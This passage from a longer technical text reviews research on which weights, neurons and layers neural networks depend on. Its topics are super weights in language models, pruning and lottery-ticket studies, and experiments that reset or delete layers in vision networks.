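Deleting a single neuron from an image network rarely changes its overall accuracy much, but deleting very few parts of a language model can ruin it if they are the important ones. The best-known example is the "super weight", which Yu and colleagues reported in 2024. Setting this single weight, out of billions, to zero makes a model's predictions orders of magnitude worse.

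The usual yardstick for language models is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P_t\Big)$$

where $P_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

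Super weights are found in the down-projection, a matrix of weights in the MLP of a language model's layer. Each layer's MLP expands its input into a larger set of neurons, then uses the down-projection to compress the result. A residual connection adds the output to a running total that all later layers receive, so one very large value in that output can affect the rest of the network.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) retested the finding in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and all five collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. They also checked 1,000 passages of text in the smaller OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes for each one.

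They argue that the collapse isn't universal, because they saw no measurable effect in five other models. But they chose the weights in those models by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues had found theirs by tracing spikes in activation. The null results show that a large weight need not be a super weight, but those five models may still have super weights.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for important neurons instead of important weights in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They added random noise to the model's input and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 neurons, most of them in down-projections in the first or last layers.

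| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |

The rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, although their abstract attributes it to a 72-billion-weight model. That larger model, a Qwen model, got about 2,000 times worse, which is still enough to make it useless.

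Which neurons were deleted mattered far more than how many. In three models with about 70 billion weights each, perplexity rose only modestly after deleting up to 1,000 of the neurons with the largest activations, or of those with the largest effect on the output as estimated from gradients. Ranking neurons by their sensitivity to noise identified a few that both other rankings had missed.

In two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting any three of the four raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but deleting all four raised it to 1.6 million. Testing the neurons one at a time would have made deleting any of them seem nearly harmless. Explaining why a network can still work without three such neurons requires separate evidence about compensation.

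### Concepts or numerical stability?

A neuron may be indispensable without representing anything worth mentioning in an explanation. The neuron with activation 5 on every input was an example, since later layers could depend on the constant. Several findings suggest that super weights and critical neurons serve a similar function.

First, the damage isn't specific to any subject. Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons whether the input was news or biography, English or Chinese, provided it was longer than ten tokens. After the deletions, three large models scored zero on seven benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming and other skills. Some of these are multiple-choice tests, on which a model that had only lost its knowledge would still guess some answers correctly, so the zeros suggest that the models no longer produced usable answers.

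The size of the collapse also suggests a disturbed calculation more than a missing concept. Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity was more than ten times higher, so it must have been assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

Some knowledge can survive the loss of super weights. After Subramanian and colleagues set these weights to zero in OLMo-7B, the model still answered 60.5% of a set of four-choice science questions correctly, compared with 73.3% before and 25% by guessing. They counted the answer the model rated most probable as its choice, so it didn't have to write anything. The facts needed for most of these questions were evidently still in the network. But OLMo-1B fell almost to chance, at 27.0%, so this doesn't hold for every model.

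Qin and colleagues take the opposite view and call their neurons functionally critical, not numerical outliers. They point out that the collapse is almost identical at 16, 32 or 64 bits of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors. But a network that needs a neuron to output a constant 5 would also fail at any precision if that output became 0. A better argument for their view is that they selected these neurons by their sensitivity to noise, and a neuron whose activation never changed would have ranked last. Even so, strong noise might disturb an activation that stays nearly constant on ordinary text.

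Fixing each critical neuron at its average activation would be a more telling test. If the model kept working, the neuron's variation across inputs would not matter much, and there would be little to interpret. If the model still collapsed, later layers would be using that variation. Earlier work by Sun and colleagues hints that the model would keep working. They found that language models contain a few "massive activations", which Subramanian and colleagues describe as staying the same whatever the input. Yu and colleagues traced such outliers back to super weights.

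The pattern of damage is therefore more useful than its size for choosing which neurons to explain. Removing the bed neuron from AlexNet lowered overall accuracy by a fifth of a point, but the scenes the network became worse at recognizing show what the neuron was for. Language models have neurons with similarly specific effects. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues of neurons that hold knowledge of particular relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Each relation was spread over many neurons, some of which served several relations, and switching off the neurons for one relation could affect the model's knowledge of others.

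## What do pruning and lottery tickets show?

Engineers prune networks because smaller ones need less memory and computation, but their results also bear on importance. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, removed 89% of the weights of AlexNet, the classifier with the bed neuron, and kept its accuracy. They retrained the network after deleting weights, so the remaining weights could compensate for the deleted ones. The result therefore doesn't establish that the remaining 11% were the weights that mattered in the original network, or that the layers that kept the largest shares were the layers that mattered.

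### Choosing what to delete

The simplest pruning rule is to delete the smallest weights, since a weight near zero usually passes on little of the activation it receives. But *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced the Optimal Brain Surgeon method, points out that a network may need some of its small weights to keep its error low.

In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed ranking weights by saliency, the change in training error that deleting a weight would cause. Deleting every weight in turn to measure this would take too long, so they approximated it. If each weight $u_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta u_i$, the error changes by about

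$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to weight $i$, and the $h$ terms are second derivatives, which describe its curvature. At the end of training the error is near a minimum, so the slopes are about zero and the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the last sum, which describes how weights interact. Deleting weight $k$ changes it by $-u_k$, so its saliency is

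$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

A weight of 1 with curvature 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 has a saliency of 0.5, so this rule would delete the larger weight first.

They tested the rule on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same chart. The predicted errors were accurate for about the first 800 deletions. After that, the true error rose faster than predicted, partly because the formula leaves out interactions between weights. For example, if the error is ½(u₁ + u₂ − 2)² and training ends with both weights at 1, deleting either weight raises the error from 0 to 0.5. The formula therefore predicts an error of 1 for deleting both, but the true error is 2.

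Popular methods for pruning language models don't require retraining. *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026) describes two that are standard points of comparison. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it receives, the same calculation that ranked fur first in the dog-head example. SparseGPT uses approximate second derivatives to choose which weights to delete, and adjusts the remaining weights to preserve the layer's output.

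Other methods delete whole neurons or channels, ranking them, for example, by the total size of their incoming weights, their average activation, or how often their activation is zero. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) reports compressing networks to 40–70% of their original size by removing neurons, without a major loss of performance. Removing even one neuron that seemed irrelevant changed what the others contributed, so the ranking had to be recalculated after each removal.

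Pruning individual weights provides much less information about neurons. In a small digit classifier with 300 neurons in its first layer, Han and colleagues kept 8% of that layer's weights. Each neuron kept an average of about 63 of its 784 incoming weights, so every neuron could have survived. The remaining weights came mostly from pixels near the centre of the image, where the digits are. This pattern shows which pixels the network used, but it doesn't rank the neurons.

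### How much each layer can lose

Han and colleagues also pruned one layer of AlexNet at a time and measured how accuracy fell. The first convolutional layer was the most sensitive to pruning, and the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, were the least. They used these results to set a separate threshold for each layer, which produced the shares in the table below. The last column is the product of the first two.

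| AlexNet layer | Original weights | Share kept | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 35,000 | 84% | 29,000 |
| Other four convolutional | 2.3 million | 35–38% | 0.8 million |
| First fully connected | 38 million | 9% | 3.4 million |
| Second fully connected | 17 million | 9% | 1.5 million |
| Last fully connected | 4 million | 25% | 1 million |

This gives step 2 limited support by showing that layers differ in how much pruning they tolerate. It does not show that the network could do without the first fully connected layer, which still has half of the surviving weights. Han and colleagues suspect that the first convolutional layer is sensitive because it receives only three colour channels and so has less redundancy.

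The pattern also depends on the design of the network. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed 60% of the channels in VGG-16, using a method that ranks channels across all layers. The second to sixth layers lost almost no channels, while the eleventh kept only 48 of its 512. This count varied little across five runs, with a standard deviation of about 3. But in ResNets and DenseNets, newer designs with many connections that bypass layers, pruning tended to be nearly uniform across layers.

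Recent work finds that layers are unequally important in some language models too. Each layer of these models has an MLP and an attention part, whose query and key weights determine which other tokens a token draws information from. *GroupMask* (2026) learns which blocks of weights to keep, and the share it keeps can differ between weight matrices. In LLaMA-2-7B, it kept 56.6% of the MLP weights but 36.6% of the attention weights. In the last ten of the model's 32 layers, it kept about 8% of the query and key blocks.

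Researchers disagree about how to predict a layer's tolerance for pruning. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that gradients shrink with depth, so it prunes deeper layers more heavily. *PALS* (2026) instead spares layers with unusually large activations. Pruning LLaMA-2-7B this way gave a perplexity of 11, compared with 24 when each layer's share of the pruning was set at random and 47 when it was based on gradients. According to *PALS*, gradients do badly because a gradient describes a tiny change and pruning makes a large one. Much the same explanation applies to the zero slopes of the copied cat neurons.

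Treating layers differently may be becoming less useful. PALS brought little benefit on newer models, possibly because their layers are more equal in importance. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) deleted 20% of the weights of Qwen3-8B and got similar accuracy on mathematics and science questions regardless of how the deletions were divided among layers. The division mattered more for s1.1-7B, and deleting 20% of the weights is a mild test. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) adds that later layers may amplify or absorb the damage from pruning an earlier one, so a layer's tolerance for pruning would depend partly on the layers after it.

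### The lottery-ticket procedure

Pruning normally starts from a trained network and keeps the trained values of the surviving weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether the surviving weights could have learned the task alone from the beginning. Their procedure works like this:

1. Give the network random initial weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
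3. Delete the smallest weights, for example 20% of those that remain.
4. Restore the surviving weights to their saved initial values.
5. Return to step 2, holding the deleted weights at zero.

After $n$ rounds at 20%, the share of weights left is

$$0.8^n$$

so ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7%. A network of 266,000 weights would shrink to about 28,600. Deleting 20% of the original weights each time would leave nothing after five rounds.

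A subnetwork is a winning ticket if, when trained, it reaches at least the full network's accuracy in the same number of steps or fewer. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks train well because they contain many subnetworks, some of which happen to start with suitable weights. They tested small image classifiers on handwritten digits and larger ones on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Weights | Share left | Accuracy compared with the full network |
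|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet (digits) | 266,000 | 13.5% | over 0.3 points higher |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 4.6% | 3.4 points higher |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 11.1% | 3.5 points higher |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 26.4% | 3.3 points higher |
| ResNet-20 | 271,000 | 27.1% | about equal, at 90.5% |
| VGG-19 | 20 million | 1.5% | at least equal |

The first four rows compare accuracy at the point in training when error on held-out data was lowest. For the last two networks, the procedure found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It found them when Frankle and Carbin raised the rate gradually from zero, although for ResNet-20 they also had to use a lower final rate.

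As a control, they kept the same connections but gave them new random starting values. Lenet then lost accuracy once about 21% of the weights were left, while the winning tickets kept their accuracy until about 2.9% were left. But the exact starting values may not matter much. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that a subnetwork could still train from new starting values if each weight kept its original sign.

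### Restoring larger networks to an early step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the original procedure fails on larger networks at their usual training settings. They compared its subnetworks with two controls that had the same number of weights. One control had randomly selected connections, and the other had the same connections as the subnetwork but started from new weight values.

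| Network | Full network | Chosen connections, original values | Random connections | Chosen connections, new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 98.3% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 93.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 73.4% |

On ResNet-50, all the care taken in choosing the weights and restoring their initial values gained only 0.6 points over random connections.

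The solution was to restore the surviving weights to their values from an early training step instead of their initial values. To explain why this helps, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same weights but showed them the training images in different random orders. They then averaged the trained copies' weights in various proportions. If the averaged networks made no more errors than the two copies, the starting weights had already largely determined the outcome. The smallest network, which classified digits, passed this test from the start. The full ResNet-20 passed it after 3% of training, and ResNet-50 after about 20%. Sparse subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they passed the test themselves.

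An early restart isn't strictly necessary. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, successfully reset large networks to their initial weights using a more stable training method. Their results also suggest that the subnetworks return to roughly the same solutions the full network had found. If so, finding these tickets requires training the full network first. The choice of surviving weights carries information from that training, which makes it less impressive that they then learn the task so well.

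### What retraining hides

If the weights or neurons that survive pruning are especially important, a network pruned at random should do much worse. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, using VGG-16, which classified 69% of ImageNet pictures correctly before pruning. They deleted the same share of channels from every convolutional layer, starting with the last, and retrained the network after pruning each layer and again at the end. The table includes the best and the worst of the six ranking rules they compared with random deletion.

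| How they chose the channels | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Smallest total weight | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Lowest average activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Smallest gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

These figures come from retraining on a tenth of the data. After retraining on all the data, deleting half of the channels at random gave an accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 67.6% for the best rule for choosing channels. On ResNet-50, random deletion was slightly better than deleting the channels with the smallest weights.

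Mittal and colleagues also tried to preserve the channels that mattered most for 52 chosen classes. After they deleted half of the channels and retrained on those classes, accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 82.0% when they deleted channels at random. This is compatible with the importance of the 20 ski-resort neurons because Bau and colleagues didn't retrain their network. Their result shows which neurons the network depended on, while Mittal and colleagues measured how well other neurons could learn to do the job.

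Retraining does hide a lot of damage. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet began to lose accuracy with about a third of its connections left when they didn't retrain it, but only with about a tenth left when they did. Retraining can't fully explain why random deletion did no worse than the other rules, however, because Mittal and colleagues found that this was also true before retraining, except in the first four layers. The ranking rules may have been poor guides to importance, since none of them measured the effect of removing a channel.

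Liu and colleagues removed channels from a trained network, then trained the smaller network from new random values, usually for more passes through the data. In nearly every case, it did at least as well as the same small network that had kept its trained weights. On ImageNet, for example, one pruned version of ResNet-34 reached 73.0% accuracy from random values and 72.6% from its trained ones. If the number of channels to keep in each layer is fixed in advance, every choice of channels leads to the same small design, so which channels survived can't explain the success of a network trained from scratch.

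The evidence is more mixed for individual weights. ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights deleted scored 76.1% on ImageNet after ordinary retraining, but 74.9% when trained from new random values. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer pruning methods also beat training from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, winning tickets outperformed the same pruned networks with new random values only at a low learning rate. Frankle and Carbin replied that the two groups' results agree for VGG-19 with up to 80% of the weights removed, but that the original values matter in much sparser networks.

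The choice of connections also seems to matter most when very few remain. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) used a simple rule to set the share of weights kept in each layer, deleted weights at random within each layer, and matched or beat all existing tickets that started from initial weights. But *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) presents a method whose subnetworks pass sanity checks that test whether the particular connections matter, not just the number per layer. With 99.3% of ResNet-20's weights deleted, its subnetwork reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.3% for the older ticket procedure. Both scores are far below the full network's 91.7%, so neither method finds a winning ticket at this sparsity.

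### Many subnetworks for one task

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, looked for good subnetworks without training any weights. They gave every random weight a score, used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusted only the scores during training. In a large random network, Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that had fewer weights than a fully trained ResNet-34 and matched its accuracy on ImageNet.

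Their argument for why such subnetworks exist also suggests that there are many. If each of $S$ subnetworks has a small probability $q$ of working, the probability that none works is roughly

$$(1-q)^S$$

This treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights. Suppose $q$ is one in a billion. A network with 20 weights has about a million subnetworks, so probably none of them work. A network with 40 weights has about 1.1 trillion, of which about 1,100 should work.

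A subnetwork that can do a task need not be the one the full network uses. The untrained network contains an accurate subnetwork, but with all its random weights active it would be expected to do no better than chance, so it can't be using that subnetwork. Selecting which weights to keep was a way of training. The question is more open for trained networks. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, but they say they did not test this.

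*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related result for language models. Many different subsets of a pretrained model's weights, even randomly chosen ones, are each sufficient for further training by reinforcement learning if they are large enough. In this training, the model learns from rewards for correct answers. But most of such a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so the result provides little evidence about which weights were needed at that earlier stage.

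Different subnetworks may share a code for a feature rather than a set of neurons. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studied small networks whose features could be identified exactly. After pruning and retraining, the same kind of feature code often appeared in a different row of the weight matrix. In a layer where each row holds one neuron's incoming weights, an explanation that named the original neuron would no longer apply, even though the network still computed the feature. Nobody can yet trace features this exactly in a large model.

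Pruning can also undermine explanations based on directions. Researchers often find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe a layer's activations using a few directions from a long list. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) notes that people who prune a model may still want to use tools trained on the original. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports that some pruning methods degrade these autoencoders more than others, and that no theory predicts when an autoencoder will remain valid. A company that explains its full model and then deploys a pruned copy would therefore have to retest the explanation on the copy.

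## Which layers matter in vision networks?

The second step of the argument is that layers differ in importance. Pruning tests this only loosely, because retraining lets the rest of the network make up for what was deleted. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested it more directly. They trained image classifiers, undid the training of one layer at a time and measured the error rate without retraining.

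### Two ways to undo a layer's training

Let $\theta_d^0$ be the random weights of layer $d$ before training, and $\theta_d^T$ its weights after $T$ passes through the training data. The first test, re-initialisation, evaluates a network of $D$ layers with the weights

$$(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_{d-1}^T,\ \theta_d^0,\ \theta_{d+1}^T, \dots, \theta_D^T)$$

The first test resets layer $d$ to its initial weights and keeps the trained weights in every other layer. The second test, re-randomisation, gives layer $d$ new random weights from the same distribution as its initial weights.

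A layer is critical if resetting it to its initial weights ruins performance, and robust if the reset barely affects performance. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) use the term "robust" in the journal version of their paper and "ambient" in the preprint. They set no fixed threshold between critical and robust layers because their results separated the two clearly.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a layer has one ReLU neuron, which multiplies an input of 0 or 1 by a weight that is 0.9 before training and 1.0 afterwards. The next layer outputs yes if the result exceeds 0.5. Resetting the weight to 0.9 changes no answers, but a fresh random weight of −0.7 makes the neuron output 0 for both inputs, so the answer is always no. A layer can therefore be robust to resetting, because the network doesn't need what the layer learned, even though the network still needs the layer to pass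 on its input.

### Where the critical layers are

The simplest network in the study classifies handwritten digits with three layers of 256 neurons and a final layer that has one output per digit. Replacing the trained weights in any layer with new random ones reduced its accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its initial weights did serious harm only in the first layer. The upper layers worked well enough with the initial random weights that the rest of the network had trained alongside, but not with new ones.

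Zhang and colleagues tested whether the first layer mattered most simply because training had changed it most. They measured the typical and the largest change in each layer's weights, and neither clearly matched how much the layer mattered. The typical change did match in VGG-16, where the robust upper layers had moved less. But some of those layers contained individual weights that had moved a long way, and resetting those layers still did little harm.

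Network width and task difficulty both affect how many layers are critical. In narrow networks trained on digits, resetting the upper layers was harmful, but it became less so as the layers got wider. Extra width helped less on CIFAR-10, which is harder than the digit task despite having the same number of classes and a similar number of training images. A network with spare capacity seems to do most of its learning in a few layers. If so, which layers are critical depends on the network's size and the task as well as on the architecture.

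VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more critical layers than the digit network, again at the bottom. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread across the network's stages, and each stage behaved somewhat like a small VGG network. A ResNet has several stages, usually four. From each stage to the next, the picture's height and width halve and the number of channels doubles, so the residual connection in a stage's first block has to convert the block's input before adding it to the output.

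The table shows the error rates when one block was reset, averaged over all blocks except the first of each stage.

| Task | Network | Error, whole network | Error, one block reset (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77 ± 1.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 8.53% | 8.87 ± 0.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74 ± 0.39% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 38.54 ± 5.36% |
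| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 32.78% | 33.84 ± 2.10% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 32.42 ± 1.55% |

Resetting a block of ResNet-50 on ImageNet raised the error by 3.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4. Resetting a block is unlikely to lower the error by much, so a spread this wide suggests that a few blocks accounted for most of the increase. Individual blocks mattered less in the deeper networks. More blocks were critical on the harder task, most visibly in small networks such as ResNet-18.

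These networks are less accurate than the ones normally used. Zhang and colleagues left out weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard average and spread. They wanted to avoid anything that explicitly pushes the weights or representations to change. Adding both lowered ResNet-50's error from 34.8% to 25.0% on ImageNet and from 8.4% to 5.0% on CIFAR-10, and the division into critical and robust layers was still clear.

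Oddly, with both additions, resetting many of ResNet-50's layers to the weights they had after the first pass through the data did more harm than resetting them to their initial random weights. On CIFAR-10, the weights were further from their initial values after that first pass than at the end of training, so later training may have partly reversed some large early changes. This explanation fits ImageNet less well.

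### Why a network can lose a residual block

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted whole layers from two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a 15-layer VGG network and a 110-layer ResNet with 54 residual blocks. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the ResNet had a modest effect if the block downsampled the image and no noticeable effect otherwise.

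The reason lies in what the next layer receives. If $y_0$ is the input and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the computations of two successive blocks, the output of a residual network is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

Deleting the first block leaves $y_0 + f_2(y_0)$, so the second block still receives $y_0$, a large part of its usual input. Without residual connections, the output is $f_2(f_1(y_0))$, and deleting the first layer leaves $f_2(y_0)$. The second layer then receives an input unlike any it received in training.

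Veit and colleagues describe this in terms of paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. They compare the paths to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, but acknowledge that the comparison is loose. Since $f_2$ is not linear, its response to $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ is not the sum of its responses to the two parts, so the paths are not separate networks.

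During training, the gradient, the signal that tells each weight how to change, shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. Nearly all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. A new network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, which kept the paths short, had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training.

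Deleting blocks mainly removes long paths. After $d$ of $n$ blocks are gone, the share of paths through exactly $x$ blocks that survives is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

With 10 of 54 blocks deleted, about 10% of the ten-block paths survive but only about 0.04% of the 27-block ones.

Residual connections also explain a difference between Zhang and colleagues' two tests. Residual blocks that were robust to resetting were usually robust to fresh random weights too, but the final layer, which has no bypass, was not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the signal bypassing these residual blocks outweighs what the blocks add to it.

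### Robust one at a time, but not together

Zhang and colleagues found that layers that are robust individually are usually not robust together, so an explanation of a network can't simply ignore all of them. In a digit network with five layers of 256 neurons, every layer above the first was robust on its own, but resetting them all together seriously harmed performance. Resetting two out of every three layers worked slightly better. Resetting every other layer worked best, and let them reset about half of the network.

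ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 showed much the same thing. ResNet-18 stayed fairly accurate when all the blocks except the first of each stage were reset together, but the deeper networks didn't. Resetting alternate blocks did less harm. In a separate experiment on a 16-block network, Zhang and colleagues put random weights into one randomly chosen block in each of the four stages, and accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%. Changing a few blocks spread through the network evidently does much less harm than changing a long run of them.

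Part of the damage from resetting layers together may be the sum of their individual effects. ResNet-152 has 46 blocks that are not the first of their stage. Resetting one raises the error on CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.2 points, so if the effects added up, resetting all 46 would add about 9 points and double the error. Redundancy would make the damage worse, because two layers may each be robust only while the other still works, like the copied cat neurons. Joint failure alone doesn't show whether the effects added up or the layers were redundant.

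There is a similar limit on how many blocks can be deleted. Deleting ten random blocks raised the error to around 20%, roughly three times that of the full network, though Veit and colleagues call this loss slight. Deleting twenty caused a severe drop in performance.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with the same blocks, all but the first of each stage, either frozen at their random initial weights or removed.

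| Task | Network | Error, all blocks trained | Error, blocks frozen | Error, blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 have the same errors in the last column because they differ only in how many extra blocks each stage has. Without those blocks, both are the same network with four residual blocks. On CIFAR-10, this small network does almost as well as ResNet-152, so the other 46 blocks are hardly necessary for that task.

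Networks trained on ImageNet do need these blocks. Training ResNet-152 without them lowers accuracy by nearly 10 points, although resetting any one of them after training lowers it by only 0.7 points on average. Testing the blocks one at a time would therefore suggest that almost none of them mattered. Zhang and colleagues add that even frozen blocks were useful on ImageNet, because their random computations helped maintain accuracy. This is true of ResNet-152, but ResNet-50 did better with no extra blocks than with frozen ones.

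A layer is "robust" only relative to the other layers, which keep their trained weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network with robust layers has fewer weights that matter, which could help explain why very large networks do well on new images. But that count can leave out only the weights in layers that can be reset at the same time without hurting performance.

### Layers that separate the classes

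A layer's contribution can also be measured without altering it. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are all layers created equal*, studied how well each layer separates the classes. Their score for two classes is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\,\lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert^2}$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the average activations for each class, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ measure how widely individual pictures scatter around those averages. If both scatters are 1 and the averages are 2 apart, the score is 0.25. Moving the averages to 4 apart lowers it to about 0.06. By the end of training, the scores in a classifier's last layer are often close to zero, which is known as neural collapse.

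In ResNets and in Swin transformers, another kind of image network, the score improved with depth, and fastest in the last layers. In ResNet-50 and deeper networks trained on the CIFAR datasets, the score hardly changed across the middle layers. Those extra layers also added very little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 94.72%, ResNet-50 reached 95.55%, and both ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 reached 95.58%. This agrees well with the finding that the four-block network did almost as well as ResNet-152.

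Zhou, Jiang and Zhu think the flat stretch shows that the middle layers are redundant and explains why pruning them works. The accuracies support this for CIFAR-10, but the score alone would not, because a layer can be necessary even if it doesn't separate the classes. In the exclusive-or network, the average activations of P and Q are one half for both answers, so their layer doesn't separate the classes at all, yet the network can't work without it.

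The finding that the last layers do most of the separating can be consistent with the VGG results, where the upper layers could be reset. The two studies measured different things, mostly in different networks, and a layer that does a lot to separate the classes might do much of that even with its initial weights. ResNets are also most prone to memorise wrong labels in their last layers, so a layer that matters for accuracy on the training pictures may matter less, or even do harm, on new ones.

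### Transformers and the position of the layers

Most new vision models are transformers, whose blocks combine attention with an MLP and have residual connections throughout. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed the parts of five such models whose output was most similar to their input. Removing eight of the 40 blocks in the largest model, DINOv2-Giant, without retraining reduced its ImageNet accuracy by less than 1% of its original value.

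They also removed attention parts and MLPs separately. In DINOv2, this did more harm than removing whole blocks, even though a block contains both. This may be because each MLP learned to work with the output of its own attention part, so removing one gives the other an unfamiliar input. The more redundant part varied between models, so attention did not matter less than the MLPs in all five.

*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search of this kind. VGGT and two related models, π³ and VGGT-Ω, work out a scene's three-dimensional shape and the camera positions from several pictures. An image encoder processes each picture, and a stack of 36 or 48 layers then combines the information. The researchers deleted each possible run of consecutive layers from this stack. A stack of $L$ layers contains $L(L+1)/2$ such runs, which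 makes 666 for π³ and 1,176 for each of the other two, or 3,018 in all.

Deleting layers did relatively little damage in two regions, a broad one early in the stack and a narrower one near the end. Deleting runs of layers that included those in between did more damage. The pattern was similar in all three models, for indoor and outdoor scenes, and for errors in both camera position and shape. In language models, by contrast, researchers more often find removable layers in the middle and towards the end.

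For deletions within the two regions, the joint damage was close to the sum of the damage from each deletion alone. Deleting a short early run barely changed the damage from deleting any second run, with a correlation of at least 0.97. When the early run reached the edge of its region, the correlation fell to as low as 0.87, and removing some of the late layers did more damage. In these models, the damage from single deletions therefore predicts the damage from joint ones quite well until too much of the early region is gone.

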